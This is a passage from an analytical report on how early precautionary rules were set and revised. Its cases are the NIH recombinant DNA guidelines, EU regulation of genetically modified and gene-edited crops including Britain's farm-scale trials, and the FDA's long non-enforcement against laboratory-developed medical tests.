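The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of physical containment, which Talbot describes:

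| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | All work takes place in airtight cabinets, through built-in gloves |

The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. The lowest used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For the higher levels, scientists had to weaken the strain further and give the committee data on how well it survived. An experiment with a gene thought to be dangerous might need a weakened strain as well as a more secure laboratory.

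These levels were informed guesses. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, describes the committee as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He directed the NIH at the time and approved the result.

### Two and a half years without a revision

Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed changing within six months. But the NIH had promised frequent revisions without setting a procedure for making them, and the rules stayed "practically frozen" until the end of 1978.

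The advisory committee started redrafting in January 1977 and published a proposal that September. Public hearings followed in December, and then experts on viruses and plant diseases met. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH, had his staff examine the legal questions. The NIH published a second proposal in July 1978, held another hearing and reviewed 170 letters before the new rules took effect on 2 January 1979.

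Environmental law also caused delays. Federal agencies must study the effects of any action that may significantly affect the environment, and the NIH issued its guidelines before finishing such a study. The guidelines were meant to last only until better evidence was available, but in May 1977 opponents filed two lawsuits that could have prevented researchers from collecting it. One sought to stop all recombinant DNA research. The other sought to block an NIH experiment designed to measure the risk, and a judge did not rule for the government in that case until March 1978.

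In this case, the chance of discovering that a rule was needless (*q′* in the model of the two mistakes above) and the chance of repealing it (*s*) were both high. But the model's "early period", when everyone bears the burden of the rule, lasted thirty months. Fredrickson calls it an "unprecedented curtailment of experimentation in biology".

### What changed the experts' minds

By about 1978, researchers had completed more than 250 recombinant DNA studies with no sign of harm. That record could rule out frequent accidents, but not the kind of rare accident people had originally feared. If one study in a hundred caused noticeable harm, 250 studies would have an 8 percent chance of showing none. If the rate were one in a thousand, the chance would be 78 percent.

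Knowledge about K-12 itself was more useful. In June 1977, experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that the strain was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. If they were right, most of the feared accidents were nearly impossible, no matter how many experiments researchers did.

Much of this knowledge came from specialists in infection, whom the committee had hardly consulted. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. When Anderson asked the members of one expert panel to raise their hands if they had handled microbes capable of causing epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Fredrickson later conceded that infection experts should have been involved in writing the guidelines from the start. The NIH could therefore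 have avoided at least some of the strictness in 1976 by choosing a better committee, without waiting for new research.

The fear of tumour viruses was harder to settle by argument. To test it, the NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin planned the experiment that opponents tried to block in court. Working with colleagues in a maximum-containment laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in some rodents, into weakened *E. coli*. They exposed mice to the bacteria and to the recombinant DNA, by mouth and by injection. This was close to the accident that Pollack had worried about, and polyoma infects mice so easily that the experiment could reveal even a weak infection.

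The group published its results in 1979. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Some forms of the recombinant DNA could infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. Putting the viral DNA into bacteria had made it much less dangerous. However, the experiments covered only one virus and a few laboratory strains, and the infections by injection showed that the risk was not zero.

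The publication came too late to be the main reason for the 1978 revision, which relied more on the Falmouth consensus, but it supported the relaxations that followed. Talbot, an NIH official, says risk-assessment experiments provided part of the scientific case for changing the rules. The NIH had already relaxed the guidelines once by September 1979, when it completed its first general plan for such research, five years after Berg and colleagues had asked for such a programme.

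### How the rules were relaxed

The most important change to the guidelines in December 1978 was a procedure for amending them. Anyone could propose an amendment, and the NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee met. The committee discussed the proposal in public and voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. Over the next few years the NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the main steps.

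| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; exemptions for those with the least potential hazard |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12; many researchers notify a local committee instead of the NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for further types of host cell; simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
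| April 1982 | Revised guidelines, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

The 1981 exemption came five years after the first guidelines. It covered most research in the field, since about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12.

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. After having a working group study the proposal, the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that kept the rules mandatory.

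### Why revision was possible

The guidelines were conditions on research grants, so the NIH could change them without a vote in Congress. It was partly luck that Congress didn't replace them with a statute. Legislators introduced at least a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, when public fear was high and the Falmouth consensus was new. Two got through committee, but none reached the floor of either house. A statute would have written the assumptions of 1977 into law, and Congress would have had to pass another law to remove them. The European Union later regulated genetically modified crops by statute, and that law proved much harder to revise than the NIH guidelines.

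The standing committee also mattered because its members already knew the subject when a proposal arrived. In 1978 it grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, public health and the environment. Their presence made it harder to dismiss a decision to relax the rules as scientists serving their own interests.

Little money also depended on keeping the rules. No company had built a business on P4 laboratories, and the firms entering the field wanted fewer restrictions. The small group of researchers depended on the same few federal agencies for grants, so persuasion and funding conditions reached nearly all of them.

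These conditions made the rules easy to loosen, because nearly everyone bound by them wanted them loosened. It is much less clear from these conditions whether the NIH could have tightened the rules if the polyoma mice had fallen ill. By 1979 thousands of experiments might have depended on K-12, and the researchers running them would have resisted tighter rules. The later record is mildly encouraging. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the NIH has strengthened the guidelines in some areas while relaxing them in others, and has extended them to synthetic DNA.

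### Scientists as their own regulators

Opponents complained at the time that researchers were judging their own work. Time's *Doomsday* quotes one critic as saying that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Berg had chosen the Asilomar participants himself, and during the conference the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter demanding that the pause continue until the public had a say. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) pointed to the researchers' funding. At the start of 1977, Harvard researchers held about $529,000 in NIH grants for recombinant DNA work, and Stanford's biochemists about $1.4 million.

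The scientists' conflict of interest is a reason to be suspicious of the relaxations, but it doesn't explain why they had earlier stopped their own experiments and accepted rules stricter than necessary. The best check on the relaxations came from people with no stake in the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted work at the two highest containment levels and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

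The 1976 rules were too strict for the biological risk, but they may still have allowed more research than there would have been without them. Fredrickson believed that without national guidelines, more towns would have followed Cambridge and regulated or banned the research themselves.

Private companies were a larger gap, because the guidelines bound only institutions with federal research money. Firms could register with the NIH voluntarily, and by 1983, 51 had registered their safety committees. Several asked for approval before producing insulin, growth hormone or interferon in large volumes. These filings are good evidence, but only about the firms that came forward. Firms had a reason not to come forward, because the NIH had limited power to protect trade secrets, although it added some safeguards in 1980. That year Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduced a bill that would have required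 only that firms outside the guidelines notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it.

### What nobody discussed

The Asilomar participants concentrated on laboratory accidents, which made their task manageable but left out much of what worried other people. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* called the eventual uses of the technology "probably the gravest threat", a concern that research on K-12 could not address. Biological weapons were not on the agenda either, because a treaty banning them was about to take effect. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

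The conference also did not discuss money. A few weeks before it, according to Cobb, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly sought a patent on a basic technique of genetic engineering. Had participants known, the public might have seen the conference as a way to get rich. *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (National Institutes of Health, 1977) records that Stanford asked the NIH to review its policy on such patents soon after the guidelines came out in 1976. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms. The first rules were therefore written just before large commercial interests arrived, and participants at a conference five years later would have found it much harder to agree on them.

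In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. They included social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities, and they discussed laboratory safety, weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms. Because they covered so many subjects, they didn't try to reach one agreement and instead published 27 separate statements, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants. The 1975 meeting had a narrower scope and produced rules that a funding agency could adopt the next day.

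Retrospectives from the anniversary year differ on the lesson. Imperiale and Casadevall call Asilomar and the guidelines a "remarkable success story", though they accept that the original fears were greatly overstated. Cobb is more critical of what the meeting left out, but argues that people should debate a technology before it is commercialised. His current example is "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, against which humans might have no defence. Nobody has built one, so a restriction now would displace no industry. But researchers could not safely run a test like the polyoma experiment on a mirror microbe unless they trusted the containment completely, so a ban on making one might have to stay in place without that kind of evidence.

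## Genetically modified crops: an early law that took decades to revise

The NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA within a few years because no legislature had to vote. In 1990 the European Community, now the European Union, wrote its rules for releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into a statute, before anyone there was selling a genetically modified (GM) crop. Legislators later replaced that statute with a stricter one but kept its definition of a GMO. They made their first large exception to it in June 2026, and plant breeders cannot use the exception until July 2028. This is the best-documented case of an early rule that locked in, although it lasted partly because voters liked it.

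### Existing statutes or a new one

The United States decided in 1986 not to write a new law. That June the White House published its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which concluded that existing statutes were mostly adequate and divided the work among three agencies. The Department of Agriculture would use its powers over plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency its powers over pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its powers over unsafe food. In 1992 the FDA said it would treat food from GM crops like any other food and invited developers to consult it voluntarily.

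This was only partly regulatory delay. Developers still needed the Department of Agriculture's permission for field trials, but they didn't have to pass a new test designed for GM food. Farmers began planting herbicide-tolerant soybeans and insect-resistant maize on a large scale in 1996. By 2002 they were growing over 39 million hectares of GM crops, according to a paper by Monsanto scientists in BCPC's *The Environmental Impact of GM Crops* (2003).

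The European directive of 1990 required a company to assess the environmental risk and obtain official consent before releasing a GMO. To sell one, the company also needed the agreement of the other member states. The directive covered organisms whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. It exempted mutagenesis, an older technique in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants.

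### Regulating the trait or the method

Canada regulates plants by their traits, while European law regulates them by how they were made. For example, two varieties of oilseed rape might survive the same weedkiller, one made by a company that inserted a gene from a bacterium and the other found by a breeder among chemically treated seeds. Canada would assess either variety if the tolerance were new. European law requires an authorisation for the first but not the second.

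A rule based on how a plant was made is useful early on, because officials can establish the method before anyone knows which traits will cause trouble, and a new method may have side effects that nobody has thought to look for. Later, as people learn which traits matter, the rule still covers harmless plants and misses harmful ones, and it needs amending each time somebody invents another method.

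American officials said they were regulating products, but in practice the Department of Agriculture also considered how a crop was made. It usually regulated a modified crop because the crop contained DNA from a plant pest, such as the soil bacterium that many laboratories used to carry genes into plants. This caused difficulties once laboratories no longer needed the bacterium.

### The halt in approvals

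European governments approved a few GM crops under the 1990 directive, then stopped in October 1998. Public trust in food regulators was low after the "mad cow" crisis, and American shipments containing GM soybeans had been arriving without labels. In June 1999 five countries, including France and Italy, declared they would block new approvals until the European Community had rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients through the food chain.

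When the EU replaced the directive in 2001, legislators had an opportunity to reconsider the method trigger, but they kept it. The new directive limited each approval to ten years and required companies to monitor their crops after sale. Two further laws in 2003 covered labelling and tracing. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a sweet maize that could be imported but not planted. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the halt in approvals had caused undue delay, but it did not decide whether GM products were safe.

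The halt gave governments time to write labelling rules, but it was a poor way to learn about the crops because governments did not set up a common experiment or say what result would end the halt. Britain did better on both counts under the same European law.

### Britain's farm-scale evaluations

In 1998 the British government's wildlife adviser, English Nature, warned that herbicide-tolerant crops could harm farmland wildlife. Farmers can spray a powerful weedkiller over a whole field of these crops without hurting them. Fewer weeds mean fewer seeds and insects for birds to eat. The biotechnology companies agreed to delay commercial planting while scientists tested whether the crops harmed wildlife.

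Britain delayed the technology rather than its regulation. A law already required approval, and the companies waited for the results before taking a step that might be hard to reverse. This is close to the approach that follows from option value. It is quite different from leaving a product on sale while the government commissions research, because the product then continues to spread.

The researchers divided each field in half. The farmer sowed a conventional variety on one side and the GM variety on the other, and managed both as if for sale. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, a later study that reused the data, gives the total as 266 fields across Great Britain. Researchers counted weeds in the crop and at the field edge, as well as seeds left in the soil. They also sampled insects and other invertebrates, partly with a suction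 device that, according to the same study, they ran for ten seconds at a time at fixed points in the field.

In *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, Squire recalls that the team reanalysed older data and concluded that it needed 60 to 75 sites per crop to detect an effect above the noise. An invented example shows why a trial might need so many. Suppose that chance alone often makes one half of a field three times as weedy as the other (a standard deviation of ln 3 in the logarithm of the ratio). Researchers would need about 58 fields to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 1.5-fold difference. With ten fields, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.6-fold or more. Neither small test plots nor nationwide planting was a substitute for a trial on this scale.

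Researchers published the results for the three spring-sown crops on 16 October 2003, and those for winter rape in 2005.

| Crop | Fields | Wildlife in the GM half, compared with the conventional half | Government's decision in March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 66 | Fewer weeds and weed seeds, and fewer of some insects | Oppose cultivation |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Fewer weeds and weed seeds, and fewer of some insects | Oppose cultivation |
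| Maize | 68 | More weeds, and more of some insects | Approve in principle, with conditions |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Fewer broad-leaved weeds, bees and butterflies | Results not yet available |

Matthew Heard and colleagues reported in 2003 that in GM beet and spring rape, the weight of late-season weeds and the number of seeds they shed were between a sixth and a third of those in the conventional crops. In GM maize, weeds weighed 82 percent more than in conventional maize. Firbank (2006) notes that for winter rape, differences in the seeds left in the soil lasted for two years after sowing.

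None of this was an effect of genetic modification itself. The government's advisory committee on releases said that the trials had measured the effects of herbicide regimes, and that it would expect similar results from conventionally bred crops with the same herbicide tolerance (SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results* (2004) reprints the advice). The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that the crops with the best and worst results for the environment were both conventional, and that the government had far less influence over how farmers managed those (Hansard (2004)). The method rule had, in a sense, led the regulator to study farming practices that mattered for the environment, but only because the crops were genetically modified.

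### How the trials changed policy, and how little grew from them

The maize result had a serious weakness because most farmers had sprayed the conventional half with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU had just decided to withdraw. A parliamentary committee called the comparison invalid and opposed commercial planting until researchers had repeated the test, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). Joe Perry and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Nature* and estimated that the ban would reduce the advantage of GM maize without eliminating it. Beckett relied on their analysis and attached the conditions that farmers would have to grow the maize as in the trials and the company monitor changes in the weedkillers used on conventional maize.

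Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the variety, dropped its plans to grow it in the UK. According to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004), the company said the conditions were still undefined and that another open-ended delay would make the five-year-old variety uneconomic. The trials stopped two crops that would probably have harmed wildlife, and the one crop they cleared was never grown commercially in Britain.

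In *Regulatory Experiments*, Lezaun and Millo (2005) describe how the argument over the trials changed. Before the results, opponents of GM crops said that the design ignored the spread of genes to neighbouring crops and that the trials might themselves contaminate the countryside. Once the results were out, many of the same people cited them as proof of harm, while supporters of the crops complained that the trials had only measured the effects of weedkillers. Lezaun and Millo conclude that the trials broke a stalemate by letting ministers decide crop by crop, though they did not produce agreement. They expected the approval of maize to become a precedent for later governments, but it did not, and British farmers have still not grown a GM crop commercially under that regime.

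Still, the experiment did what its sponsors asked. In about five years, it gave ministers a usable answer to a specific question about crops that were not yet on sale. This was possible because the companies agreed to wait. Farmers also lost little by waiting, because a government study had found that the available GM crops offered them only limited benefits in Britain.

### What American fields taught Europe

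Evidence on GM crops accumulated despite Europe's caution, because farmers elsewhere were planting them. The US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies for a report in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Its committee also compared trends in cancer and other diseases in the United States and Canada with those in Britain and western Europe, which served as an unplanned control group because people there had eaten much less GM food. The committee found no pattern suggesting that the crops caused disease, though comparing national trends is a crude method and would miss a small effect.

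Many American farmers also came to rely on one weedkiller, glyphosate, and weeds evolved resistance to it. The committee called this a major agricultural problem. Resistance takes years of spraying over large areas to spread, so the British trials could not have measured it. Some evidence about GM crops did require wide use, and Europe got it from American farms without planting the crops itself.

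By 2010 the European Commission had summarised 25 years of research by more than 500 independent groups, much of it EU-funded, and concluded that GMOs were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The EU was therefore likely to discover that the rule was too broad, but it turned out to be unlikely to act on the discovery.

### Gene editing and the 2018 ruling

Gene editing made the old definition much harder to apply. With CRISPR, a tool researchers described in 2012, a breeder can change a chosen spot in a plant's DNA without adding anything from another species. French farmers' groups went to court over whether such a plant was an exempt mutant or a GMO, and on 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it was a GMO. The judges read the exemption as covering only mutagenesis techniques with a long safety record, and reasoned that exempting newer ones would defeat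 the directive's precautionary purpose.

This was a defensible reading of the 2001 text, but it had odd results. A breeder who changed one letter of DNA on purpose needed a full risk assessment, while one who irradiated seeds and caused thousands of random mutations needed no approval. The two methods could sometimes produce the same plant, and no laboratory could then tell which method had been used. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges this and cites a 2021 Commission study that found the existing law unfit for such plants.

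The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. The Parliament adopted its first position in April 2024, negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and the Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026.

The new regulation covers plants that breeders have edited or given DNA that conventional breeding could also use, and sorts them into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, with limits on the number and size of the changes. Once an authority has verified that plants meet these criteria, the law treats them like conventional plants, and food from them will not need a GMO label. Category 2 covers the rest, which have more complex changes and stay under the GMO rules with some adaptations. Plants with genes from species they cannot breed with remain fully subject to the old rules.

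Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, describes the change as a move from regulating plants by how they were made to regulating them by their final genetic make-up. That is true of category 1, with an exception. A plant edited to tolerate a weedkiller cannot enter category 1, however small the edit, because such crops can encourage resistant weeds and heavier spraying. The British trials and the American experience both support that concern. But legislators acknowledged in the preamble that the problem arises "regardless of the breeding technique". The exclusion does not apply to conventionally bred varieties with the same tolerance, so regulation of this trait still depends on how the plant was made.

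### Where the reform stands in late 2026

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, every gene-edited plant remains subject to the GMO rules. The Commission still has to adopt detailed rules on what breeders must submit and how authorities will verify category 1 status. It collected comments on these rules until 28 September and scheduled a conference on implementation for 3 December. If the timetable holds, the regulation will apply almost exactly ten years after the ruling that made the correction necessary.

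Two lawsuits could still overturn the regulation. Slovakia is suing the Parliament and the Council, and a German organic plant-breeding association has brought a separate case with other plaintiffs (GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). Neither suit automatically suspends the regulation. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said his government was worried about the possible health effects of modified foods (Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026)).

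England, which can write its own rules since Britain left the EU, moved faster and passed a law on gene-edited plants in 2023. Its regime also faces a legal challenge. Case (2026), in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*, reported that the challenge could force changes to the regime and that a hearing on the remedy was due in November.

### Why the law moved so slowly

The directive took decades to revise partly because amending it required a proposal from the Commission and majorities in both the Parliament and the Council, where governments had disagreed about GM crops since the 1990s. They could rarely assemble a qualified majority even to approve or reject a single crop. In 2015 they agreed to a compromise that let each country ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half did. By reducing the conflict, the compromise also reduced the pressure to reform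 the directive.

People had also built businesses on the rule, so it became entrenched much as the practices in earlier cases had. Organic farmers and firms that label food "GM-free" depend on a system that identifies and traces GMOs. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austria's GM-free food sector, welcomed Slovakia's lawsuit and complained that category 1 plants will escape labelling and tracing. The coalition behind the German case includes plant breeders, farmers, food processors and traders, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*. Their losses may be real, since a firm that promises GM-free food will find it harder to keep that promise.

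A rule that keeps an industry small also leaves fewer firms to lobby for changing it. In Europe, companies that might have benefited from a revised GM law had become scarce. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops solely for European farmers.

Supporters of reform then disagreed about patents. Small breeders feared that a few large companies would own the edited traits, and the dispute held up negotiations for years.

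Lock-in does not explain the whole 36 years, because many Europeans disliked GM food. Britain's public debate in 2003 found general unease and little support for early planting. A law that most voters want is not locked in merely because biologists think it too strict. The law's narrower problem with gene editing is better evidence of lock-in. The Commission itself found in 2021 that the law was unfit and in places unenforceable, yet correcting it took five years, and the correction does not apply for another two.

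### What the delay cost

Estimates of the cost differ enormously, mainly because they count different things. Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that European farmers would gain €443 million to €929 million a year, or one to two euros per EU resident, if they could plant the GM crops already available elsewhere. The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours biotechnology, estimated the possible gains from gene editing across the whole economy at hundreds of billions of euros a year. That figure is closer to a forecast than a measurement because it depends on products that do not exist yet.

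In 2022, Emma Kovak and colleagues estimated that if Europe had adopted GM crops as widely as the United States, it would have avoided greenhouse gas emissions equal to 7.5 percent of those from EU farming. Most of this reduction would have come from higher yields reducing the need to clear land in other countries, which is the hardest part of the calculation to check.

Jack Heinemann and colleagues took a much less favorable view of GM crops in 2013. They compared yields over several decades and found that western Europe, without relying on GM varieties, had done about as well with maize as the American Midwest and better with rapeseed than Canada. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the crops, because the regions differ in climate, subsidies and much else. But it makes it hard to believe that western Europe lost a great deal by not relying on the existing GM crops.

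Nobody can observe the crops that European breeders never tried to develop because they did not expect approval, so any estimate of their value is a guess.

### The American framework has aged too

Because the United States relied on old statutes, it had no special law to repeal, but its agencies were left with powers that Congress had designed for other problems. When glyphosate-resistant weeds spread, the Department of Agriculture had little power to act on that evidence in its reviews of new crops. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that once the department had found a herbicide-tolerant alfalfa not to be a plant pest, it had no authority to restrict the crop because of heavier weedkiller use.

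Organisms modified with new methods could also fall outside the plant-pest trigger. In 2011 the department decided it had no jurisdiction over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass, because the developer had used no plant-pest DNA. In 2016 it said the same about a mushroom edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly. Both decisions followed from the wording of the rules and had little to do with the risk of either organism. Existing rules fit animals even less well. The FDA reviewed a fast-growing salmon under its rules for veterinary drugs and took about twenty years to approve it.

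Officials did try to modernise regulation. The FDA proposed in 2001 to make its food consultations mandatory, but never finished the rule. The Department of Agriculture proposed new rules in 2008 and again in 2017, and withdrew both. In 2020 it adopted a revision that exempted some plants that conventional breeding could have produced, much as the EU's category 1 does. In December 2024 a federal judge in California struck the revision down because the department had not properly justified the exemptions, and the department returned to its earlier rules.

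## Medical laboratory tests: decades of US non-enforcement

For decades the FDA said that a 1976 law covered medical tests that laboratories make for their own use, but it chose not to enforce the law against them. When it tried to enforce it in 2024, a federal judge ruled within a year that the law did not cover those tests.

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Doctors send in blood or tissue and get back a result, and the laboratory generally doesn't sell the test itself, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA's Attempt to Regulate Lab-Developed Tests Struck Down in Federal Court*. Other tests come as kits, which a manufacturer sells to many laboratories. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, manufacturers need the FDA's permission before selling most new kits that pose any real risk. The FDA thought the same law applied to laboratories,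 because the same chemicals and instruments do the same job whoever puts them together. But it first said so publicly in a 1992 draft, and it continued to use its enforcement discretion to leave nearly all laboratories alone.

Laboratories did have another regulator, the agency that runs Medicare, which oversees them under a 1988 law called the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). According to the Congressional Research Service, CLIA requires qualified staff, quality controls, a director responsible for the test methods, and proof several times a year that the laboratory gets its tests right. Inspectors check whether a laboratory measures accurately, but not whether the measurement means anything for the patient. A laboratory that reads a gene correctly can therefore pass inspection even if it is wrong that the gene predicts heart disease.

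### How the tests outgrew the policy

In 1976, a typical laboratory-developed test was a simple procedure that hospital staff ran in small numbers for patients in the same hospital. The doctor often knew the people running it. Leaving such tests alone did the public little harm.

Twenty years later, Myriad Genetics was testing women from across the United States for inherited breast cancer risk at one laboratory in Salt Lake City. By the 2010s, laboratories were selling tests that screened a pregnant woman's blood for signs of fetal disorders or helped choose a cancer patient's drugs. The policy had also given companies a reason to prefer laboratories to kits. A firm with a new test could seek FDA approval for a kit, or it could open a laboratory and start selling results immediately.

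The FDA could not follow this in detail because it did not require laboratories to register their tests or report failures. It had to estimate how many tests existed, and arrived at almost 80,000 in about 1,200 laboratories.

### Drafts, a failed bill and a rule

In 2006 the FDA proposed to regulate tests that feed several measurements into a formula, but it never finalised the proposal. In 2014 it published a broader plan to require laboratories to notify it of their tests, then phase in reviews over nine years, starting with the riskiest tests. The notification requirement would have provided information at little cost. The FDA shelved the whole plan in November 2016, days after the presidential election, saying it wanted to give Congress a chance to act.

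Congress came close to creating a new system for regulating all diagnostic tests in 2022, when a Senate committee approved the VALID Act as part of a larger package. Academic medical centres lobbied against the bill, and congressional leaders left it out of the final legislation.

The FDA then acted alone. Its final rule of May 2024 added ten words to a definition, so that diagnostic products were devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The FDA believed the statute already covered these products, so the added words changed little by themselves. The main change was the accompanying policy to end the general non-enforcement over four years, as Medical Laboratory Observer reported in *FDA takes action aimed at helping to ensure the safety and effectiveness* (2024).

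### What each side knew about bad tests

The FDA's best-known evidence was a set of 20 case studies from 2015. One covered OvaSure, a blood test for ovarian cancer that LabCorp launched in 2008. In the published study, the test detected 95.3 percent of cancers and correctly cleared 99.4 percent of healthy women. But ovarian cancer is rare. If one woman in 2,500 has it, testing a million women would find 381 of the 400 cancers and produce about 6,000 false positives, so only about 6 percent of positive results would be right. LabCorp meant the test for women at high risk. Even if the disease were ten times as common among them, most positive results would be wrong, and a woman might have her ovaries removed because of a false positive.

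OvaSure also shows that the FDA could act against a single test if it found a reason to treat that test as an exception. The agency sent LabCorp a warning letter, arguing that the test did not count as laboratory-developed because researchers at Yale had designed it. LabCorp withdrew the test within months.

The Association for Molecular Pathology, which represents specialists in genetic testing, replied that FDA review would not have prevented many of the problems in the 20 cases. The cases also don't show how common bad tests are. Among tens of thousands of tests, these 20 could be nearly all the bad ones or a tiny fraction of them, and the FDA could not tell which, partly because it had never asked laboratories to report.

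The laboratories did better in comparisons of accuracy. Annette Kim and colleagues (2018) examined 6,897 results from laboratories testing standard samples for mutations in three cancer genes. Laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved tests were both more than 97 percent accurate. This is strong evidence for those three genes, where everybody agrees on what the mutations mean. It is little help in judging a test like OvaSure, whose problem was what doctors would conclude from the result.

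Theranos is harder for defenders of the existing system to explain. The company began selling blood tests to the public in 2013. Many were laboratory-developed, and some ran on the company's own machine, which did not work properly. CLIA inspectors found serious failures, but only in late 2015, after a former employee complained. Theranos then voided two years of results from its machine.

Covid-19 provided something close to a trial of FDA review. After the government declared an emergency in February 2020, laboratories needed the FDA's authorisation for their own coronavirus tests. The official test kits were faulty, and university laboratories with working tests lost weeks before the FDA let them start without waiting for its decision. But two FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, reported that the reviews found problems in the test's design or in the evidence that it worked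 in 82 of the first 125 applications from laboratories. This experience supported both the laboratories' argument that review can hold up urgent tests and the FDA's argument that laboratories often make mistakes that a reviewer can catch.

Laboratories worried most that patients would lose access to tests. Only about 4 percent of the tests doctors ordered at the University of Utah's hospitals in 2021 were laboratory-developed. Many such tests are for rare conditions, and a laboratory that runs one a few dozen times a year might drop it rather than pay for an FDA application. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports a coalition of health care organisations' complaint that the rule could have burdened laboratories financially, stifled innovation and harmed patient care.

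The FDA put numbers on the dispute three times, most recently when it removed the rule. These are its estimates of what the country loses and saves each year without it, from FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025):

| Billions of 2024 dollars a year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits lost | 1.0 | 3.7 | 11.8 |
| Costs saved | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.9 |

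By the FDA's central estimates, removing the rule costs the public about $2.3 billion a year more than it saves. But the ranges for costs and savings overlap, and the FDA concedes that the country might be better off without the rule. The FDA also left out any effect on innovation, one of the laboratories' main objections. The ranges are too wide to settle the argument, even though the FDA had almost half a century in which it might have collected better data.

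### Did the judge rely on the text or on the history?

The laboratories' trade association and a molecular pathologists' group both sued. On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of a federal court in Texas decided the two cases together and threw out the entire rule, according to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025). The opinion mostly doesn't support the explanation that the FDA had waited until the industry was too entrenched to regulate.

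Jordan started from the statute's definition of a device, which lists physical things such as instruments, machines, implants and reagents. In his view, a laboratory test is a service in which professionals use "an assortment of physical tools" (quoted in Mondaq's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA*). On this reading, the FDA may regulate the reagent and the machine, but not the work of testing. *Heather Pearson and David Wilson Examine Latest Development in Attempt to Regulate* describes another argument from the same statute, that its approval procedure assumes a product with ingredients and components that officials can sample, which a service does not have.

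He also pointed to CLIA, in which Congress had dealt with laboratories separately. He cited history as further support: the FDA had said nothing for 16 years after the 1976 law, Congress had considered several bills on the subject without passing them, and the FDA's claim went against what he called "longstanding industry practice". But Pearson and Wilson note that Jordan considered the plain meaning of the text sufficient on its own.

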